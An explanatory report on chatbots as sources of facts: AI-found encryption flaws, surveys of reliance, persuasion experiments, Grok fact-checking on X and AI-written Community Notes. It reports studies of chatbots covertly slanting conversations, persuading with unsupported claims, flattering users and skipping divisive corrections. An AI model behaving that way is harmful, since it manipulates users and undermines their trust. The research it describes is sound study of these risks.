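Claims to have broken a cipher are normally easy to check. A company could decode a message that a sceptic had encrypted, which would prove the weakness without revealing the method. But this would still tell attackers which cipher to study, so the public has to rely on people with access. According to The Record, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid after a briefing from the US.

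The official warnings were hard to interpret without the findings. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay's *The world is not ending* (2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. The companies' behaviour may be more informative. They had planned to move their systems to post-quantum encryption several years from now, but brought the date forward to the first half of 2027.

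The Rupture Brief points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and a few government officials are keeping the location of these weaknesses to themselves. Those people know which protections to replace first. The NSA also collects foreign intelligence, so it could have a use for weaknesses in other countries' systems, although none of the published statements suggests that it has exploited them.

The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies announced no pause in their joint statement. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country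 or a few laboratories.

Recent mathematics supports Goldwasser on this point. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about how hard it is to compute a certain function of a matrix. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). OpenAI began its work on Navier–Stokes after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems. Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour of a flaw can be enough for others to set their agents looking for it. By that reasoning, the December announcements may also have led rivals to think a search was worth paying for.

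A pause could still be useful if rivals needed longer to find further weaknesses than the world needs to change its encryption. If rivals are only a few months behind, a pause would mean that defenders learn about some weaknesses from an attack. The dates of the two companies' discoveries would help outsiders estimate how far behind rivals are, but the companies are also withholding the exact dates.

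## ChatGPT and its rivals as a default source of facts and advice

Someone who asks a chatbot whether a cold remedy is safe with their blood-pressure tablets has no program to check the answer, as a mathematician can check an oracle's proof with Lean. They must either trust the answer or look elsewhere. Surveys give a rough idea of how many people do each, though the most quotable figure is a mistake.

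### How many people rely on chatbots

In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that a fifth of chatbot users, or 10% of all adults, had turned to a chatbot "for emotional support or advice". The question was not about settling facts, but in October 2026 a claim spread that one American in ten already uses a chatbot as an oracle. Fortune's *The GPT Oracle* (2026), by the anthropologist Webb Keane and the AI researcher Ambuj Tewari, describes the 10% as people seeking emotional support or companionship, although Pew asked about companionship separately and got 4%. The essay's headline said one in ten Americans were "reviving the pagan practice of prophecy". Five days later, *Arvind Narayanan says chatbots could become a ‘truth oracle’* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that 10% of Americans already treated chatbots as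 a truth oracle.

The Pew survey also found that 49% of US adults use chatbots and 24% do so daily. The most common purpose is searching for information (42% of adults), compared with 20% for medical advice and 13% for news. The Reuters Institute's annual Digital News Report (2026) covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10%, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

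Fewer than half of active chatbot users (44%) trust AI-generated news, and only 4% regularly click through to the original sources. But in *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) surveyed 1,505 US adults for Elon University, and 66% of users said they cross-check answers against other sources. The two results are compatible if people check only occasionally, or only when a lot depends on the answer. In the same survey, 73% of users said they follow a chatbot's recommendations at least sometimes, and 49% said a chatbot had played a part in managing a medical condition.

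Survey estimates of how many adults use chatbots differ widely. Pew found that only 49% ever used one, but three months later Rainie and Anderson found that 65% had used a language model in the past week. Growth is unlikely to explain the gap, so the samples or the wording probably differ, and it would be unwise to rely on either figure alone.

### Handing over a judgement

Surveys depend on people knowing how they use chatbots. Cheng and colleagues looked at the messages themselves, and sorted personal questions by how much of the judgement the user was giving away. Someone unhappy at work could ask for help in any of these ways:

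| Task | Oracle role | Non-oracle role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding people | Interpreter: "Why is my manager avoiding me?" | Contextualizer: "What might explain it?" |
| Judging | Evaluator: "Is that unfair?" | Deliberator: "What would make it fair or unfair?" |
| Choosing | Decision-maker: "Should I resign?" | Strategist: "What are my options?" |
| Expressing oneself | Ghost-writer: "Write to my sister and explain." | Editor: "Make my draft warmer." |

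A language model sorted the prompts, and its labels matched those of each of two human annotators on a little over 70% of a test sample. Cheng and colleagues first applied it to about 68,000 public prompts, most of them from a collection of ChatGPT conversations that runs from April 2023 to May 2024. Most prompts were not personal questions. When people did ask a chatbot to explain or judge someone's behaviour, more than 90% of the requests took the oracle form. When they wanted help in choosing what to do, about 45% of the requests were for a decision. The overall oracle share did not change significantly over those 14 months.

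A longer record came from 52 volunteers, who let the researchers' software analyse 140,834 of their messages, sent between December 2022 and August 2026. For the same person, the odds that a personal question was an oracle request rose by 40% a year. If half of someone's personal questions were oracle requests one year, about 58% would be the next. Oracle requests stayed flat as a share of all messages, partly because people asked for less ghost-writing. But the total number of messages the volunteers sent about doubled each year, so the number of oracle requests more than doubled.

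Only 12 of the 52 volunteers correctly named their most frequent role. As a group, they ranked decision-maker third among their uses when it was first, and deliberator second when it was second to last. "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" one wrote. Nearly all accepted the analysis as accurate, though people who defer to AI might be expected to accept an AI's account of their habits. Afterwards, 19 said they planned to rely on chatbots less in this way, while about half the group thought their overall use was already about right.

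The participants were unusual, because Cheng and colleagues recruited only regular users of ChatGPT or Claude who discussed personal matters with it, and most of those who qualified didn't complete the study. The participants' messages show that heavy users leave more judgements to the chatbot than they realise, but not how common this is in the population or whether anyone took the advice.

Keane and Tewari think people ask machines to decide partly because the machines are opaque. Many forms of divination use chance, such as opening a Bible at random, so that no person seems to have chosen the answer and it looks disinterested. Similarly, nobody can follow how a chatbot reaches its answer. An experiment by Cheng and colleagues is consistent with this view. They had 520 people discuss a personal decision with a partner labelled either as an AI or as another participant. Oracle requests made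 up 20% of messages to the "AI" and 11% of those to the "human". However, both partners were language models, and the one labelled human was imitating a person, so its manner may explain some of the difference.

### How far an answer can move people

Controlling a chatbot's answers matters only if the answers change what people think or do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how much a chatbot can change people's opinions when its developer or operator wants it to. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader and rated it again. The AI moved them 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions.

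The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and listeners could barely tell who had made things up. This suggests that users may not notice when an oracle gets worse.

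In another trial, people could give away part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. But most of these effects wore off. Among people who answered again five to ten months after discussing a policy, the AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on new donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

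All of these people had agreed to a conversation with someone trying to persuade them. The covert experiment on universal basic income by Velez and colleagues came closer to ordinary use. The chatbot brought up the policy in only 3.4% of conversations, usually in a few sentences. The experiment found a 1-point shift, compared with 21 points for one open conversation.

Rarity is only part of the explanation. Velez and colleagues estimated that even among people who received the argument, the effect was about a fifth of that of the open conversation. People with more than twice as many of these exchanges were no more persuaded, but they rated their chatbot as slightly more biased than users of an unmodified chatbot rated theirs, and they were less willing to keep using it.

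An oracle's users, by contrast, raise the subject themselves. The closest comparison is a smaller test within the same study, in which Velez and colleagues paid nearly 3,000 participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It gave either a balanced appraisal or a favourable one. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, a measure that compares a change with the normal spread of opinion. The shift was 0.03 for the hidden basic-income campaign and 0.36 for the open conversation. More than half of the social media effect remained three weeks later. A slanted answer to a question someone has asked may therefore shift attitudes several times as much as a hint dropped into a conversation about something else, although the tests covered different topics and the participants were paid to ask.

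### Why authority might concentrate

A handful of companies could plausibly end up answering most of the world's questions, because competing with them is so expensive. Bengio estimates that matching the leading companies' models would take billions of dollars, nearly all of it spent before the first user arrives. A company that spends $5 billion and has a billion users has spent $5 on each. A rival with ten million users would have to spend $500 on each to match it, so it must charge more, lose money or offer a weaker model.

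Some people who never chose to use a chatbot get AI answers by default when they search the web. In the Pew survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, while 49% use chatbots, so at least a tenth of adults read the summaries without using a chatbot. Google, which runs both the dominant search engine and Gemini, can show an AI answer to someone who was looking for a list of links.

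Habit helps keep people using chatbots. During the first four weeks of the experiment by Velez and colleagues, before any covert persuasion began, participants' average trust in the unfamiliar chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. Companies also have a commercial reason to encourage reliance. Cheng and colleagues retrained small models to leave more of the thinking to the user, and people comparing answers preferred those from the original, more oracular models 54% of the time. A company that trains on users' immediate preferences will therefore tend to make its models more oracular, whether or not anyone there intends it.

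Traffic to publishers' sites, meanwhile, will fall by more than 40% over three years, according to a Reuters Institute forecast reported by EnterpriseAM. Cherwell (2026), an Oxford student newspaper, reports that many news executives expect AI to make direct relationships with audiences harder to maintain. If so, publishers will need the chatbots' audience more than an AI company needs any one publisher. Reuters Institute's *Your AI butler will serve you “factslop”* warns that this could starve the institutions that supply chatbots with facts. That would also leave users with fewer independent places to check an answer.

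Influence over the answers becomes more valuable as the audience grows. An owner can add the same line to a system prompt for a thousand users or a billion with the same effort. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had equal access to persuasive AI, the suppliers could still favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A government that wants to suppress a story has fewer companies to pressure. Outsiders benefit too, and Chua (2026) observes in *Where Truth Lies* that a website cited by chatbots reaches their users without paying for distribution. Owners, governments and outsiders would then all have more reason to spend money on shaping answers than they had when readers were scattered across thousands of outlets.

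### What the market looks like now

The evidence supports the first steps of this argument better than the idea that it ends in a single winner. There are two leaders, ChatGPT and Gemini, and Gemini's maker also owns Google Search. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and Gemini has more than a billion monthly users, according to company figures collected in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026). Rainie and Anderson found that 43% of US adults had used ChatGPT in the past week and 38% had used Gemini, compared with 19% for Microsoft's Copilot, 13% for Meta AI, 9% for Claude and 7% for Grok.

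Users are less attached to one chatbot than the argument from habit implies. In the same survey, 41% of adults used at least two, 46% of users said they compare answers across models, and 51% had dropped a chatbot because it performed badly. The survey counted people, not questions, so someone who asks ChatGPT twenty questions a day and Gemini one counts equally for both. Still, an owner who made a chatbot's answers obviously worse would lose customers to rivals they already use.

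Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it cheaper to enter the market, because a small team can offer a serviceable oracle without training a model. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot with web search and voice, partly on DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model. More than 3,000 people used it for months and on average rated it favourably. Attracting users is harder than building a chatbot. Velez and colleagues paid theirs, and only 3% of US adults had used DeepSeek's own chatbot in the past week.

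Competition protects users only when competitors make different mistakes. In the autumn, several chatbots relied on the same obscure one-person website for facts about the US midterm elections and repeated some of its errors. Someone who compared two of them might have been reassured to find that they agreed.

On present evidence, authority is concentrating in a few companies rather than one, and users can still leave. Publishers have the weakest protection because they can't easily refuse the terms set by the largest chatbot companies. Their decline would worsen every chatbot's answers at once.

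### Narayanan's forecast of a truth oracle

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, said in an October 2026 speech at a journalism conference that chatbots could become what people treat as a "truth oracle" within a decade. He called this neither inevitable nor necessarily desirable. Fortune reported the speech, and Abu-Fadel summarised it.

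Narayanan's forecast depends on chatbots becoming more reliable. Companies now combine language models with tools that search the web, retrieve documents and analyse data, and he expects this to make many familiar errors rarer. He compared the change to Wikipedia, which people once distrusted and many now consider authoritative. He thinks chatbots will come to answer "virtually all" straightforward factual questions, such as who is running for office. That would leave journalists with contested questions, storytelling and work in which they are open about their own perspective.

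Wikipedia's reputation improved as it became more reliable, which is an encouraging precedent for chatbots. But the comparison is misleading in one respect, because readers can see who changed a Wikipedia article and argue about it in public, and they can't do that with a system prompt. Even Narayanan's example of an easy question, who is running for office, depends on somebody finding out the answer. In the case of the one-person election site, chatbots had come to rely on too few people doing that work. Better retrieval wouldn't solve this problem, because it finds the best page available but doesn't fund the writing of a better one.

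Narayanan seems to see this, since he called the imbalance of power between AI companies and publishers the "real crisis". The imbalance pushes the price of licences below what the journalism is worth. He proposes giving journalists a "seat at the table" when companies shape their algorithms, modelled on the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions. He also proposes a political coalition of independent creators and established outlets, which might support a tax on AI and social media companies.

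The tax addresses the shortage of reporting most directly, provided the money reaches reporters, but it would not change who controls the answers. A board could affect the answers, but it could review only a small fraction of the billions that chatbots give, so it would have to judge general rules, such as how a system ranks its sources. Journalists would have a stake in those rules because their employers are among the sources. A board with power over rankings would also risk the political capture that Evans and colleagues feared.

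### Do chatbots pull people towards the centre?

Some writers think the spread of chatbots is good for public debate. The philosopher Dan Williams has argued that they draw opinion towards expert consensus, and in March 2026 John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times published a simulation in which chatbots moved people towards the political centre. Kotran, who credits both, explains that social media companies profit from engagement, so their feeds favour whatever provokes people. A chatbot answers the question someone asks, and its most important customers are lawyers, bankers and consultants, who won't pay for a system that gets the facts wrong. By this reasoning, people who ask a chatbot instead of scrolling through a feed should hear more from good sources and less from the fringe.

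Kotran asked Claude which of four cold medicines would suit someone taking one drug for diabetes and two for blood pressure. An emergency physician thought the answer was reasonable, and better than most people would find by searching. Conversations with AI have also reduced belief in conspiracy theories, by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite. That is a larger effect than the open conversation in their own study had.

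However, those chatbots were set up to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which chatbots talked people into conspiracy theories. Chatbots can move people towards or away from expert views, depending on what developers and operators ask for. It's also too early to see a pull towards experts in how people get their news. According to the Reuters Institute, social media and video networks have overtaken television and news organisations' own sites and apps as the most widely used way to get news. Chatbot use is growing from a much smaller base, and people who start using chatbots don't necessarily give up those networks. A simulation can't settle whether they will, because it only shows what would happen if people behaved as its author assumes.

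A chatbot may also give accurate answers to a lawyer and agreeable ones to everyone else. The Decoder mentions the risk that personalised answers will reinforce what users already believe, and sycophancy adds to that risk. On contested subjects, it isn't clear what a chatbot that moderates users' views ought to do, because expert consensus is not the same as the political centre. If most economists reject a tariff that most voters support, an answer that follows the economists will differ from one that takes a middle position.

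Even if the optimists are right, a chatbot's owner could misuse the trust it earns. Cheng and colleagues suspect that when a chatbot is reliable about medicines, people also come to trust it on questions where it has no special knowledge. As more people follow it to good sources, its owner could later steer more of them elsewhere. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders put the same questions to a chatbot every week and look for changes, since covert persuasion has to appear in the answers. That would catch an owner who altered a neutral system, but if the system was slanted from the beginning, the auditors would first have to agree on what a neutral answer looks like.

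## AI fact-checking on the social network X

Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI runs both the social network X and the chatbot Grok. People who doubt a post on X can tag Grok, or its rival Perplexity, in a reply and get that system's verdict within minutes. They can also wait for a Community Note, a short correction that X displays under a post only if volunteers who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. AI now writes about half of the notes that X displays, but people still decide which ones appear.

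### A verdict from one chatbot

"Is this true" was the most common message to Grok in the six months after it joined X in March 2025, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected every English-language fact-checking request that X users sent to Grok or Perplexity between February and September 2025. The 1,671,841 requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots, and most concerned politics, economics and current events.

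On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Both chatbots fell short by a statistically significant margin. The versions of Grok that developers use through a programming interface agreed with the fact-checkers more often, at a rate not significantly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. The Grok bot on X may have done worse because it had different instructions or did less searching. A good test result for a model doesn't guarantee that a product built on it will do as well.

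### What agreement measures

When two fact-checkers disagree about a post, no verdict can match both of them. Even a system that was always right would therefore score well below 100%, so Grok's 54.5% is not its accuracy.

The agreement rate also doesn't distinguish small differences from large ones. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both assessed. In 13.6% of cases, one rated a claim true and the other rated it false. They differed less sharply on the remaining third or so, for example because one gave an uncertain rating.

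High agreement with fact-checkers doesn't prove much skill either. If they rated 60 of the 100 posts false, a program that answered "false" every time would agree with them on 60. A chatbot that had learned from the fact-checkers' own articles would also score higher by repeating their mistakes. The comparison does show that Grok's verdicts on X agreed with a professional's less than a second professional's would have, but it can't show whether Grok or the professional was right when they disagreed.

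### What people do with the verdict

In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Participants' responses depended on their political party when they knew that a verdict came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

People who sent fact-checking requests to Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Supporters of both parties asked more often about Republicans' posts than Democrats' posts. Both chatbots were also more likely to rate Republicans' posts inaccurate, as professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters did in earlier research. If people choose a fact-checker by party and discount the one the other side uses, correct verdicts may not reach the people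 who most need them.

Most of Grok's verdicts reach few people besides the user who asked for them. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok in many languages from its first three months on X. Users wanted to verify something in 17.8% of the exchanges and asked for other information in 36.6%. More than three-quarters of users asked Grok only once. The median reply from Grok got 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies.

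*@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collects more than a million posts from conversations involving Grok. Within the same conversation, Grok's posts drew 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than people's posts. Yet users often asked it to settle political arguments. One asked which of three candidates a Nigerian voter should choose on competence, capacity and credibility, and Grok gave Peter Obi "a narrow edge". This answer had the same form as a reply about a date or a photograph, although no fact-checker could mark it right or wrong.

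### When the verdict is wrong

An early experiment showed that an AI fact-checker can do harm even when it catches most falsehoods. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5, a model long since replaced. It correctly labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false. But it labeled only three of the 20 true ones as true, four as false and the rest as uncertain.

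The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. ChatGPT's fact-checks did not improve it, while human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points. Almost all of that gain came from people believing more of the true headlines, which ChatGPT could seldom confirm. Belief in true headlines fell by about 13 points when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when it was unsure about them.

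Chatbots that search the web can confirm far more true stories, which probably helps explain why Renault and colleagues found a benefit. But people who follow correct verdicts will also follow some wrong ones. The risk is greatest soon after an event, when there is little reliable reporting to search. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (June 2025) described Grok's trouble checking claims about a conflict that had filled X with fake and recycled footage. Indicator, which tracks the posts that users most often ask Grok about, thinks Grok's assessments may be right more often than wrong, but strongly advises against relying on any single assessment of fast-moving news or images of war.

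### A test with the evidence supplied

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested whether better evidence would help models check political claims. They gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had already rated. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that they lacked enough information.

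The score was macro F1, which works label by label. Suppose a model calls 100 claims "False" and is right about 60 of them, while PolitiFact gave that label to 80 claims in all. The model's precision is 60/100 = 0.6 and its recall is 60/80 = 0.75. F1 combines them as

2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67.

Macro F1 is the average over all six labels, so a model cannot do well by handling only the common ones.

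In Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 without search or supplied evidence. Models that reasoned before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models rarely found relevant pages. When the researchers gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles from a database of about 24,000, the best score rose to 0.90.

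That result is less impressive than it looks, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. A model only had to recognise which article matched the claim and copy the label. The test shows that models can use an existing fact-check, which is valuable because false claims often recur, but it doesn't show that they can check a new claim.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Today's models would probably be better at finding and weighing evidence, but they still need someone to have gathered it. Research cited in *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) found that during the 2022 US midterms, fact-checking organisations typically published four days after a false story first appeared.

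### How opponents approve a note

Community Notes began in 2021 as an attempt to correct posts without giving the platform or any expert the final say. Volunteers propose notes, and other volunteers mark each one helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). An algorithm then looks for notes whose support doesn't depend on the raters' viewpoint. It predicts the rating that rater u will give note n as

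r̂ = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n.

- μ is the overall average rating.
- i_u is the rater intercept, which is higher for people who rate generously.
- i_n is the note intercept, which measures how helpful people find the note after allowing for viewpoint.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

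The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, without data on which party they support. In practice, these viewpoints correspond closely to left and right. According to Laprevotte, the main conditions for displaying a note are that i_n is at least 0.40 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5.

To see why a one-sided note fails, suppose that μ is 0.3, that all raters are equally generous (i_u = 0) and that every rater's viewpoint is either +1 or −1. Eighteen raters on the +1 side mark a note helpful, and two on the −1 side mark it unhelpful. Leaving aside a penalty that the algorithm also applies, the best fit satisfies

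0.3 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.3 + i_n − f_n = 0,

so i_n = 0.2 and f_n = 0.5. The note fails even though 90% of its raters approved of it, because the algorithm puts most of that approval down to their viewpoint.

Suppose that 80% of the raters on each side find a second note helpful. The ratings don't vary with viewpoint, so f_n = 0 and i_n = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. This note passes the threshold despite a lower approval rate than the first note's.

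It still has to wait for enough ratings. The penalty pulls the intercept towards zero, as if each note started with about nine ratings of no value. With k real ratings, the second note's score is

i_n = 0.5 × k / (k + 8.97).

At 20 ratings the note's score is only 0.35, and it doesn't reach 0.40 until the note has 36. Requiring more ratings stops a few early enthusiasts from getting a bad note displayed, but it also delays good notes.

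X displays only about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 undisplayed notes that had met every other condition in the main algorithm. A third of them would eventually pass if further raters responded as the first ones had, but 44% of the older notes in this group received no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

Laprevotte suggests displaying a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures of support and opposition from the two sides, as those of several notes X has already displayed. In a replay of past data, this rule selected three-quarters of the notes X had displayed and almost 36,000 others. It would have displayed the notes they had in common a median of only 0.9 hours sooner than X did, so its main benefit would be that more notes are displayed.

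### What opponents' agreement leaves out

A note's score measures whether both sides accept it, not whether it is true. In practice the two often coincide. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. Notes may be less accurate on subjects where the raters know less or share a misconception.

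The larger problem is missing notes. The algorithm withholds an accurate correction if one side dislikes it, just as it withholds the one-sided note in the example. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, examined false claims about the 2026 US midterms and found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of them, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Readers who assume that a post without a note is accurate will often be wrong.

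Raters can also abuse the system. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated group of 5 to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes of its choice. Other research found that accounts could build a false record of agreeing with both sides and then use it to manipulate the results.

### AI notes against human notes

Since September 2025 X has let people run AI programs that propose notes. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built one and ran it for three months. Grok searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, decided whether a note was justified and wrote it. The program wrote no notes on 36% of the posts it retrieved, mostly because people were unlikely to see those posts as misleading.

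It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. But X let AI writers add notes to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so when a post had both kinds of note, the human one usually came first. The median human note collected 51 ratings and the median AI note 22. This put the AI notes at a large disadvantage, because X's formula penalises notes with few ratings.

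Individual raters scored AI notes higher than human ones on average. On a scale from 0 to 1, the advantage was about 0.10 among politically neutral raters, similar among left-leaning raters, and only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. These averages support Li and Bakker's description of the AI notes as more acceptable across the political spectrum, but their main statistical model implies that the raters furthest to the right preferred human notes.

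They also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note was rated higher in 54% of the rest. This is good evidence that a well-designed program can match volunteers, but weaker evidence that it is much better.

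R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers all AI writers from September 2025 to March 2026, reports that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. These rates seem to contradict Li and Bakker's, but the two comparisons are biased in opposite directions. R Street's favors the AI because AI writers received posts that users had already flagged, while people could write about any post, including obscure ones that few raters would see. Li and Bakker's favors people because human notes had a head start.

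### Mistakes in AI notes

Raters in Li and Bakker's test were more likely to credit AI notes than human notes with good sources and neutral language. They were also more likely to call AI notes unnecessary. When they found fault with a note, they gave this reason in 37% of ratings for AI notes and 26% for human ones. The program often treated jokes, satire and opinions as factual claims and corrected them. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which it lacked special tools to detect.

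Journalists have found worse errors. *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), a Columbia Journalism Review article, describes two AI notes that human raters kept from appearing. One called Donald Trump a "private citizen" during his second term, and the other dated an incident to September 2025, "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021".

In October 2025 the television channel MSNBC posted footage of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston. An AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a Community Note that wrongly dated the video to 2017. The users who rate notes did not approve it, and only some users could see the draft, but screenshots circulated. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that he later deleted. The AI writer eventually proposed a correction to its own note. The voting rule had worked as designed, but people treated an unapproved draft as a finding because it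 looked like a Community Note.

### X as the main author of its own notes

Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator, which worried that a handful of hobbyists and researchers had gained so much power. In October, *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reported that ownership was even more concentrated, with X itself running the six AI writers that dominate the program.

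Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, describe the company's Community Writer system. In June 2026 it produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones. One model selects posts that seem likely to get an approved note. Two versions of Grok, one of them with extra training on what people previously found helpful, then research the post and draft corrections. Other models reject drafts that seem likely to fail. Once a note is posted, a program checks its ratings every minute and deletes it if it seems unlikely to be approved, sometimes after only three ratings.

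This resembles the training on approval that makes chatbots sycophantic, except that the approval must come from people who disagree with each other. Flattery is harder because whatever pleases one side tends to annoy the other. But the system also learns which subjects to avoid. The largest stream of posts that the writer monitors includes 73% of those on which a person wrote a successful note, but only 56% remain after the selection step. Because this approach discourages accurate corrections that would divide raters, the system is unlikely to supply many of the missing election notes.

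SpaceXAI has published the AI note writer's code, and the writer's notes go through the same entry tests and voting as anyone else's. The company can change Grok's replies to users without outside approval, but it can't easily get a slanted note past raters with opposing views. Having the writer skip certain posts would be easier, because raters only vote on notes that have been submitted. Other contributors can fill some of the gaps. Of the posts with a displayed note, 30% had no AI note, while 42% had notes only from AI.

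### Speed, coverage and outside judgement

Grok answers requests for verification within a median of 2.7 minutes. In the data that Bobek and colleagues collected, users made these requests a median of six hours after the post, and the first displayed note came after 21 hours, so Grok's lead was about 15 hours.

Grok's head start over notes matters because posts spread quickly. Miller and colleagues cite a finding that reposts fall by 46% once a note appears, but Laprevotte cites evidence that about 80% of a post's engagement has already happened by then. If reposts follow that pattern, the note prevents 46% of the remaining 20%, or about 9% of all reposts. However, Grok's reply typically reaches only a few dozen people, whereas everyone who sees the post after the note appears also sees the note.

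Grok has a clearer advantage in coverage. Of the posts that people asked it to verify, 10% received any note and 2.2% received one that X displayed. For the other 98%, users in practice had either Grok's verdict or no verdict on X. A checker somewhat less reliable than a professional may be worth having for these posts, if users treat its answers as leads to follow up.

The two methods also overlap. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of human-written notes cited Grok as a source. Since February 2026 X has also offered Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and volunteers help to revise. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) analysed 19,146 versions of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. Volunteers' suggestions improved the notes, most of all when they challenged the draft's main claim. But X displayed Collaborative Notes less often than notes written by people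 alone or AI alone, largely because too few volunteers took part.

AI cannot make up that shortage without removing the outside judgement that gives notes their value. R Street Institute calculates that volunteers supply 304 ratings for every AI note that X displays and 908 for every human one. Good AI writers therefore get more notes displayed from the same number of ratings, but Grok may be reducing the number that volunteers supply. Indicator describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who found that requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below their earlier trend in the three months after Grok's launch. The study based that trend on only three months, so it can't rule out other causes, and Bobek and colleagues found no sign that posts with more questions to Grok got fewer notes. If Grok is drawing volunteers away, it is also weakening the main check on the notes it writes.

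## Measuring political neutrality, and the US rule that requires it

X displays a Community Note only when people on opposing sides find it helpful, so the system doesn't need a definition of political neutrality. A chatbot answers without that check, so anyone who wants it to be neutral must decide beforehand what a neutral answer looks like. Since July 2025, US policy has required federal agencies to buy only neutral language models, but people use "neutral" to mean several different things.

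### Four neutral answers to one question

Suppose a user asks whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. If neutrality means accuracy, the chatbot should report what researchers know about deterrence, cost and wrongful convictions, and how sure they are. If the evidence mostly favours one side, the answer will too. If neutrality means equal treatment, the chatbot should make the best case for each side with equal care, even when one case is weaker.

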